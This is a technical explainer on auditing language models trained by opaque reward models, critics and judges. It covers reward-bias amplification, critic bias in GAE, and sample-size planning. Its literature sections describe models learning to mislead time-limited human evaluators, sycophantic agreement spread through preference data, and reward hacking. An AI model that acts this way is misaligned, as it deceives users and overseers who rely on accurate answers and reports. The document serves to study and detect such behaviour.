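# Auditing readable AI outputs that were trained by opaque evaluators

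## How an opaque evaluator shapes a readable output

Developers finish training most language models with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Often a person can read the outputs, but the scores come from a second neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why one output got 2.1 and another 1.8. Auditing such a system means working out which features of the outputs came from training on those scores, frequently after the developer has stopped running the scoring network.

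A hypothetical insurer wants one-page summaries of building inspection reports, some of which are two hundred pages long. Its engineers fine-tune a general language model on a few thousand summaries written by surveyors. The model then writes two summaries of each report, surveyors pick the better one, and the engineers train a second network to predict those picks. That network takes in a report and a summary and outputs one number. The last stage doesn't involve the surveyors. The model writes summaries, the network scores them, and an update shifts the model towards whatever scored well, thousands of times over. The insurer then ships the summarizer and archives the network. Although any claims handler can read the summaries, no one at the company can read the reasons for their scores.

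The insurer is fictional, but its three-stage training method is standard. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the three stages to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had already used much the same method to build a summarizer of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied the approach to whole books.

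The summarizer is the policy, the model in training, which maps an input to a text (or, in other systems, to an action). The scoring network is the evaluator, a term that covers anything whose scores drive the policy's updates. Its score is the proxy reward, and the quality that the score stands for is the true reward. For a summary, Stiennon and colleagues define the true reward as how faithfully the text conveys the original to somebody who reads only the summary. The insurer's training loop computes only the proxy reward.

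### Four kinds of evaluator

The insurer's network is a reward model, which developers train on preference data to give a whole response a single score. They usually don't deploy it with the model it was used to train. The exception is best-of-N, where the deployed system drafts N responses to each request, scores them with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score.

At each point in a half-written summary, a critic, or value model, predicts the reward that the current policy will end up earning, and the training algorithm uses this prediction to compute its updates. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reward model stays fixed, while developers refit the critic after every batch because the policy it evaluates keeps changing. The policy does not need the critic once it is deployed. In *EVOL* (2026), a system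 that recommends learning paths to students, the critic even trains on simulated data about the student's progress that the deployed policy never receives.

Many current pipelines have no critic to audit. GRPO, a training algorithm from DeepSeek, instead compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), this saves close to half of a run's memory. Other pipelines still use a critic. *T1* (2026), for example, trains an agent for computer terminals alongside a critic, each with 122 billion parameters.

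A judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade outputs, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that the judge scores one by one. It can give reasons for a grade, but those reasons are also generated text and may have little to do with what produced the grade. The judge also isn't deployed with the finished model. A developer who uses it to test that model is relying on the same evaluator that was used in training.

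In a debate, one model defends an answer, an opponent argues against it, and a judge's verdict determines the reward. The reward is based on the whole exchange, so it depends on how well the opponent argued as well as on the answer. Users normally get the answering model without the opponent or the judge.

### The objective and its optimum

Whatever the evaluator, the usual training objective for a language model has the same two parts, a reward and a charge for moving away from the starting model:

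$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training prompt (an inspection report) from the collection $D$, and $y$ is a response (a summary). $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$ in response to $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. $r(x,y)$ is the proxy reward. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the policy before the loop began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

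*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the responses varied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the best policy writes the single highest-scoring response every time.

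With the charge in place, one policy beats all others, and it has a formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses. It only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, so papers often omit it and write $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where ∝ means "proportional to". *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. For any policy $q$, the objective at prompt $x$ can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi^*$.

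Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. That reading is easiest to see in the ratio between two responses to the same prompt, where $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

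If the reward model added five points to every summary of one report, nothing would change, because only the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt matter. The size of a gap can be judged only after dividing it by β. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing β by $c$.

The formula is also the basis of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO by solving the formula for $r$, so that the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward. An auditor of a DPO model will find no reward model in the archive, but whatever influenced the human choices still influences the policy.

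### From 1% of answers to 80%

Suppose the phrase "on balance" appears in 1% of the starting model's summaries, and the insurer's reward model scores summaries with the phrase 0.3 higher than similar ones without it. Nobody asked for this bonus or knows it exists, but it may have arisen because the surveyors slightly preferred writers who sound judicious.

A bonus of 0.3 is small. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a score gap of $d$ means that a person picks the higher-scoring response with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. That probability is 95% for a gap of 3 but only 57% for a gap of 0.3, which is close to chance. Since the phrase appears in one summary out of a hundred, the bonus adds 0.003 to the average score, too little for an engineer to notice on a score chart.

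The odds of the phrase start at 1 to 99. By the formula, training to the optimum with β = 0.1 multiplies them by $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^3$, about 20. The odds become 20 to 99, so the phrase appears in about 17% of summaries. With β = 0.05, the factor is $e^6$, about 403. The odds become 403 to 99, and the phrase appears in about 80% of summaries.

The optimum at β = 0.1 stops at 17% because the KL penalty for using the phrase much more often would outweigh the added reward. Raising the phrase's frequency from 1% to 80% of summaries would increase the average reward by 0.24, but it would also move the policy 3.2 units of KL divergence from the reference, for a penalty of 0.32. Halving β would reduce that penalty to 0.16, which is less than the gain in reward.

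| β | Share with a bonus of 0.3 | Share with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 7% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 60% |

The values of β in the table are ordinary. *REBEL* (2024) used 0.05 for summarizing Reddit posts, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* used 0.02 for most runs, and Lamparth and colleagues also used 0.02 in an experiment. But each of those runs had a reward model with its own scale, so one can't use a published β to look up the spread of a phrase in the table.

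Restarts make β even harder to interpret. Some developers stop training partway, make the current policy the new reference, and continue. Each round applies the factor again, so two rounds at β = 0.1 multiply the odds by $e^3$ twice and end at 80%, although the configuration file lists 0.1 throughout. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the general rule that $k$ rounds act like one round at β/k. Its experiments match the rule for the proxy reward, but the true reward was significantly higher with restarts than with a low β, which the rule does not explain.

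The example assumes that summaries with the phrase are like the rest in every other respect that affects the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact condition without this assumption. It compares the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's responses to a prompt that have the trait with the average over those that don't. The optimum makes the trait more common exactly when the first average is larger, and it multiplies the trait's odds by the ratio of the first average to the second. When β is small, a few responses with very high scores can dominate an average, so a trait can spread even if responses with it have a lower mean score. A trait that the starting model never shows cannot spread this way, because its odds start at zero.

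Real runs also fall short of the optimum. PPO (proximal policy optimization, the older standard algorithm) and GRPO optimize surrogates that only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, and engineers can stop a run at any point. The table gives the direction and possible size of the push, but a particular run may end well before reaching that size.

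The evidence that most closely matches the example of slight preferences turning into large habits comes from Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, from before and after preference training, continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. The verb "underscore" went from 4 uses per million words to 125. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts matched for length and content, where one abstract contained many more of the words whose use had risen. People chose the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of about 0.1 (the right-hand column of the table).

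The fit is only suggestive. The abstracts in a pair differed in many words at once, so the bonus for any single word was presumably even smaller. The two Llama versions also differ in training other than preference training. And the raters' taste does not explain the rise of "nuanced", the word that rose most, because the word-heavy abstracts that contained it received only 46.6% of the choices. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word stood out to readers.

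Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect more directly, using sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When they applied best-of-N with increasing N, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

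### What reading the output can settle

A claims handler can check each sentence of a summary against the inspection report and find them all accurate. But the starting model could have written thousands of other summaries of that report, many just as clear and accurate, and the evaluator's scores determined which ones became likely. The summary's readability doesn't explain why training favored it over equally readable alternatives.

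The spread of "on balance" hardly matters, but the same arithmetic applies to any trait that a summary either has or lacks, such as leaving out the surveyor's doubts about the roof. If confident summaries score 0.3 higher, these omissions spread just as the phrase did. They are also much harder to spot, because the claims handler is meant to read the summary instead of the report. Stiennon and colleagues saw a milder case in their own summarizer, which learned to write longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of their larger model's advantage over its imitation-trained counterpart. Each long summary was readable, but a reader could not have detected the trend toward length from any single one.

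Policies far more transparent than a language model also don't show why training produced them. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trains decision trees small enough for a person to follow every branch, using PPO, which relies on a neural critic. Someone who reads the tree can tell exactly what it will do with any input, but the reasons training arrived at this tree rather than another of the same size lie in the reward and the critic's estimates.

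The evaluator's influence shows up in how often an expression appears across readable outputs. Wu, Li and colleagues' *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) calls an expression a tic only if it is observed repeatedly across comparable contexts or recurs within a long conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stray reward for creature metaphors that looked harmless in any one answer. The insurer can easily check for such changes if the starting model still exists. "On balance" should appear about twice in 200 summaries from the starting model, compared with about 34 times in 200 from the model trained at β = 0.1.

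That only works for a trait that someone has thought to count, and more evaluators mean more traits to check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models on a set of reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour, and acknowledges that each signal "has its quirks". If the total reward is a weighted sum, an unintended bonus $b$ for a trait in a signal with weight $w$ multiplies the odds of that trait by $\exp(wb/\beta)$. A signal with a tenth of the main signal's weight can therefore have the same effect on the odds if its bonus is ten times as large.

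## Listing the evaluators and the flaws each could pass on

The auditor should first list everything that scored, ranked or filtered the outputs, because a minor reward signal can spread a habit as far as the main one. Each entry should state what information the evaluator had and what its decisions could change.

For the insurer's summarizer, the reward model is the obvious entry. Suppose the auditor also asks the engineers how they chose their training data and how they picked the version to ship. The list might then look like this:

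| Evaluator | Information it had | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that discarded "unclear" summaries by surveyors | The summary | Which summaries the policy learned to imitate |
| Surveyors choosing between two summaries | Both summaries, and as much of the report as they had time to read | The reward model's training data |
| Reward model | The summary and the first 40 pages of the report | Every update in the last stage |
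| Engineer choosing among saved versions | Average reward-model scores and a dozen summaries | Which version shipped |

If the surveyor's doubts about the roof are on page 140, this reward model has no basis for marking down a summary that leaves them out. The clarity filter never received any of the report, and it could easily give a low rating to a summary full of "may" and "could not confirm".

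Filters on fine-tuning data are easy to overlook because they run before anything engineers call a reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a fairly modest set, with rules that remove endless repetition and harmful content and specialized models that remove unnatural mixtures of languages. Other filters select for style. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that ranked fine-tuning data using a checklist that included conversational style. The report credits that data with making Alibaba's coding model more inclined to anticipate a user's follow-up needs. An auditor who searched only the reinforcement learning rewards for the origin of this habit could miss it.

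One round of filtering can spread a trait only so far. Suppose the insurer drafts eight summaries of each report and fine-tunes on the one with the highest score. In the worst case, the filter keeps a summary with "on balance" whenever at least one of the eight contains it. A phrase that appears in 1% of drafts then appears in at most $1-0.99^8$, or 7.7%, of the fine-tuning data. If reinforcement learning starts from that rate instead of 1%, with a bonus of 0.3 and β = 0.1, the optimum rises from 17% of summaries to about 63%. *RubricHub* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the same rubrics select the fine-tuning data and then supply the reward. The right baseline for such a pipeline is the model from before the first filter, because the rubrics have already influenced the model that enters reinforcement learning.

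Some evaluators influence the policy without scoring its outputs. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the judges that train the policy first learn to match the preferences of a "gold-standard" judge, so that judge belongs on the list too. Benchmarks can also belong there. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented language model whose developers used a benchmark called RULER as their main guide when designing its training on long documents. They tried several filters for those documents and kept one that discards the texts a file-compression program shrinks most and least. RULER didn't score any training example, but it influenced which documents the model learned from.

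If the policy writes out its reasoning, the list should also record whether any evaluator scored that reasoning during training. Reasoning that was scored is weaker evidence of why the model acted as it did, as OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns.

### When the evaluator is a pair of models

Preference data can be made without a scorer. For 125,000 of the pairs used to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the developers always treated the response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and the response from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected, without comparing the two.

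In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced sycophantic agreement to this rule. They asked models factual multiple-choice questions, objected to correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3's rate rose from 12% to 32% during its DPO stage. Qwen3-32B switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When they trained only on the pairs from these two models, the rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, it fell to 0.6%.

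The mathematics of DPO suggests why. If one model wrote every preferred response and another wrote every rejected one, the implicit reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the preferred and the rejected writer give to the response $y$. This reward favours whatever the preferred writer does more often than the other, including giving way to an objection. The pair of writers is in effect the evaluator. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on different pairs of writers, and the log of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

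The flaw could have been predicted by identifying the two writers and testing each, which is a good reason to record who wrote both sides of every preference pair. Reading the data would not have revealed it. Only 4% of the Olmo 3 pairs contained a conversation of more than one turn, and in the 11 where a user corrected a fact, no model abandoned a right answer. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method ranked as most responsible didn't reduce the behaviour either. The evidence comes from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, so it may not carry over to larger models.

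Reused outputs don't always carry their writer's traits. In subliminal learning, a model fine-tuned on number sequences from a cat-loving model sometimes starts to prefer cats. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that in open models this effect depends on LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and disappears when all the weights are trained. They trained their models only to imitate the number sequences. When Blank and colleagues trained a model to imitate the preferred responses alone, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with DPO. So if time is short, the auditor should trace the writers of preference pairs before the writers of imitation data.

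### Four classes of flaw

For each entry on the list, the auditor can ask what flaws it might have passed on and what it would take to notice them. The answers fall into four classes:

1. Flaws that are plain in a single output, but that people miss because the score is high and nobody reads it, such as a refusal that wins a high grade from a judge.
2. Flaws that are visible only in counts over many outputs, such as the creature metaphors in OpenAI's models.
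3. Flaws that are visible only against ground truth, an independent record of the right answer, such as a wrong answer with a persuasive argument.
4. Flaws that are visible only on inputs the auditor did not try, such as a Pong player's reliance on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

A plain flaw is the easiest to find because a reader needs to see it only once. Someone who reads 50 random outputs has a 92% chance of seeing a flaw that affects 5% of them, but only a 39% chance if it affects 1%. Reading the highest-scoring outputs improves the odds, because a flaw that the evaluator rewards will be more common there.

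### Counting a habit that has doubled

An auditor can't conclude anything from a single use of "on balance", and comparing how often two models use a rare phrase takes far more outputs than anyone will read by hand.

Suppose the phrase has gone from 1% of summaries to 2%. At β = 0.1, a bonus of only 0.07 is enough to do this, which corresponds to surveyors choosing the summary with the phrase 51.7% of the time. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two rates. The usual approximation for the number of outputs needed from each model is

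$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times(0.0099+0.0196)}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, so it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the models don't differ. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real doubling four times out of five. With 2,300 summaries from each model, the auditor should expect about 23 uses of the phrase from one and 46 from the other.

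In a sample of fifty summaries from each model, the phrase would appear on average once in the trained model's sample and 0.5 times in the other. There is a 36% chance that the trained model's sample doesn't contain the phrase. By the same formula (rough for such small counts), a sample of fifty has 80% power only if the habit has risen from 1% to about 16%.

| Rate before | Rate after | Outputs needed from each model |
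|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

These figures assume that the outputs are independent. Ten summaries of one inspection report provide less evidence than one summary of each of ten reports, because a report about a mouldy basement will prompt the same words every time.

They also assume that the auditor knew which phrase to count. Testing 200 phrases at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms even if training had changed nothing. Dividing the 5% by 200 fixes that, but the auditor then needs more outputs, about 6,000 per model, to detect a phrase's rate doubling from 1% to 2%. Alternatively, the auditor can find suspicious phrases in one batch of outputs and test only those in a fresh batch.

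A script can count a phrase with almost no effort. Counting something like overconfidence requires a person or a judge model, whose mistakes then affect the count. If the same judge model was used in the training run, it may well miss the habit it rewarded.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Counting cannot show that an answer is false. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this class, but its meaning is now disputed.

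Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories. For each question, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. They used PPO with two reward models. The general one was fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and the task-specific one was fitted to people's judgments of such arguments. In a separate programming experiment, each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest.

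They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, giving them the story and three minutes for each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning. The correct answers came from the benchmarks, and those for the stories were based on three to five readers who had no time limit.

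| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs in all three settings, while correctness barely rose. Evaluators with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers, which would give an error rate of 50%. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness rose and the model misled people far less.

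Wen and colleagues presented this as an accidental result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Neither reward model received the story during the reinforcement learning. The policy received only the beginning, cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable by GPT-4o's assessment. Because the policy usually couldn't find the answer and the reward models couldn't check it, training could improve little except how convincing the policy sounded.

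Chandna and colleagues then reran the general reward model's experiment with a newer Llama model, written-out reasoning and the full story for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. In their rerun of the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It didn't fall this time, so the missing story can't fully explain the earlier fall.

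Wen and colleagues defended the design by arguing that real evaluators often lack the time or the information to check. That fairly describes many pipelines, including the insurer's. But it means the study is evidence about evaluators that lack the source, and only weak evidence that preference training misleads people when the evaluator has the source. The rebuttal has gaps too. It reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve the corrected model's wrong answers. For the programs, it found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem statements, but it did not test how much this mattered.

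An appendix to the original paper lists the inputs of the task-specific reward model as the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument. The story is not on the list, and an auditor filling in the "information it had" column would have noticed the omission.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later ran experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Where training and prompting methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the claims less accurate. Some of the models had been deliberately trained to persuade, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary preference training has the same effect. It does suggest that an evaluator that rewards persuasion will tend to make models less accurate.

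To check against ground truth, the insurer has to give a surveyor the whole report, a stack of summaries and no time limit. Three-minute readings aren't reliable enough, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators were wrong about the stories more than 40% of the time even before the reinforcement learning.

### Inputs nobody tried

Ground truth helps only on the inputs somebody tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Tests on levels with the coin in its usual place cannot distinguish running right from seeking the coin.

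An auditor can also miss the sycophancy in Olmo 3 by using the wrong inputs. Blank and colleagues chose 1,000 questions that every model in their study answered correctly the first time, so an auditor who asked each question once would have found no difference between the models. By the formula above, an auditor who objects to the answers needs only about 63 conversations per model to detect a rise from 12% to 32%.

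Changing the standing instructions at the start of a conversation can hide a trait. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned model named the wolf in about 50% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same instructions as in training. Without those instructions, it did so in 13%, close to its 9% before fine-tuning.

No audit can cover every input, but the auditor can use the list of evaluators to decide where to start. The insurer's reward model received only the first 40 pages of each report, so the auditor should test the summarizer on reports where the bad news comes after page 40. The surveyors compared finished summaries and never argued with the model, so the auditor should also try telling it that a correct summary is wrong.

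## Checking the critic in actor-critic training

The insurer's list of evaluators may be missing a critic. If the insurer's engineers used PPO, they trained a critic alongside the summarizer, and they could easily forget to mention it because a critic never supplies the score for a finished summary. Whether the critic's errors can shape the summaries depends largely on λ (lambda), the setting that controls how far the training algorithm relies on the critic's estimates. At λ = 1, the errors make training noisier without favouring any habit. Below 1, they can cause the summarizer to learn habits that the reward model doesn't reward.

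### Why a baseline adds no bias

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ is the report plus the summary so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The reward model gives the finished summary a score $R$. To raise the average score, the training algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's weights θ. The gradient of any probability $p$ equals $p\,\nabla\log p$, and a summary's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

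$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The policy gradient algorithm samples summaries and raises the probability of every token in them in proportion to the score. This works on average but is very noisy. If all summaries score between 9 and 11, every token gets a large upward push, and those in better summaries gain only because their push is slightly larger. Subtracting 10 from each score would leave pushes between −1 and 1.

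The subtraction is safe even if 10 is the wrong number. Let $b(s)$ be any quantity that depends on the state but not on the token chosen next. Its average contribution to the gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s) \;=\; b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;=\; b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Such a quantity is a baseline, and the critic's estimate $V(s_t)$ can serve as one. The difference $R - V(s_t)$ then estimates the advantage of a token, meaning how much better it is than what the policy usually does from that state. A bad critic makes this estimate noisier, and enough noise can ruin a run, but on average it doesn't favour one token over another.

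### Where bias enters

$R - V(s_t)$ is a noisy guide to a single token, since $R$ also depends on every token that follows. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reduced the noise by using the critic a second time, as a stand-in for the rest of the outcome. Their method, GAE, starts from the change in the critic's estimate at each step:

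$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, where it equals $R$, and $V$ is zero once the summary has ended. The full formula also has a discount factor, which language-model pipelines usually set to 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline. At λ = 0, every token but the last is left with only $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. The state $s_{t+1}$ includes the token just chosen, so the proof that a baseline cancels out does not cover $V(s_{t+1})$.

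Suppose the summarizer has reached the roof and can write either "The roof is sound" or "The surveyor could not confirm the roof's condition". For simplicity, treat each phrase as one action. Both lead to summaries that score 0.5 on average, but the critic values the state after the first phrase at 0.7 and the state after the second at 0.4. Its later estimates are correct. The first phrase gains $0.7 - V(s)$ immediately and then loses 0.2, weighted by λ, when the estimate returns to 0.5. The second gains $0.4 - V(s)$ and then another 0.1, also weighted by λ. The gap in estimated advantage is

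$$(0.7 - 0.2\lambda) - (0.4 + 0.1\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\cdot 0.3$$

The true gap is zero. At λ = 0.95, the critic's error creates a spurious gap of only 0.015 if it lasts one step. If the same error lasts for $n$ steps, the gap grows to $(1-\lambda^n)\cdot 0.3$. Errors in text probably last longer than one step, because neighbouring states differ by a single token.

| λ | Gap if the error lasts 1 step | Gap if it lasts 100 steps |
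|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same power of λ sets how much of the final reward reaches an early token. *VAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, reports that with λ = 0.95, a token 100 tokens before the end receives 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, of the final reward. Almost all of that token's estimated advantage comes from the critic.

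*VAPO* makes λ depend on the response's length $l$, as $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha l)$. The final reward then reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of length. An auditor therefore needs the value of α as well as the label "length-adaptive". *VAPO* used 0.05, which gives a weight of about two in a billion. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5, which gives 0.51.

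Schulman and colleagues also show that GAE is equivalent to giving the policy a modified reward, $\delta_t$, at each step and discounting later rewards by λ. The critic's contributions to these rewards cancel at λ = 1, except for the baseline, but not at lower values, where the critic supplies part of the reward and so belongs on the list of evaluators. Developers keep refitting the critic to observed rewards, so further experience can correct its errors, unlike a reward model's. But the correction may come too late, because once the policy has almost stopped writing "could not confirm", the critic gets few new examples of how such summaries score.

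### The answers that got shorter

In an experiment at ByteDance, a critic appears to have led a model to write shorter responses, though nothing in the reward favoured them. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve competition mathematics problems with long chains of reasoning. A rule-based checker scored only the final answer, giving 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and there was no KL penalty. The researchers followed two common practices, setting λ to 0.95 and initializing the critic from a reward model. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

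When Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by token position, the earliest tokens had the most inflated ones. They attribute this to the critic having started as a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so it tends to give low scores to incomplete ones. When it is used as a critic, its estimates rise as the response gets longer, and each rise counts as a positive δ for the tokens before it. They argue that this biased the policy towards early tokens and hence towards short answers.

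The GAE formula suggests a more direct way to get the same result. Suppose the critic undervalues every unfinished answer by 0.3. Ending the answer replaces that low estimate with the actual reward, so the final token gets a spurious bonus of 0.3. A token followed by 100 more gets a bonus of only 0.3 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.002. Stopping therefore looks better than continuing by nearly 0.3, even if both would earn the same reward. A critic that overvalued unfinished answers would encourage padding instead. If an auditor finds the insurer's summaries getting shorter, the cause could be a critic that started as a copy of the reward model, rather than the reward model itself.

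Yuan and colleagues made two changes, which they call VC-PPO. They pretrained the critic on the actual rewards of responses from a frozen policy. They also set λ = 1 for the critic, so that its targets were the final rewards, while keeping a lower λ for the policy. After the pretraining, the length collapse no longer occurred.

Their headline result is a rise from 5.6 to 49.0 on AIME, an American mathematics competition. That comparison also changes the maximum context length, from 8,000 tokens for the baseline to 16,000 for VC-PPO. With 8,000 tokens for both, the rise is from 5.6 to 41.9, which is still large:

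| Method, 8,000-token context | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO, no critic | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4 |

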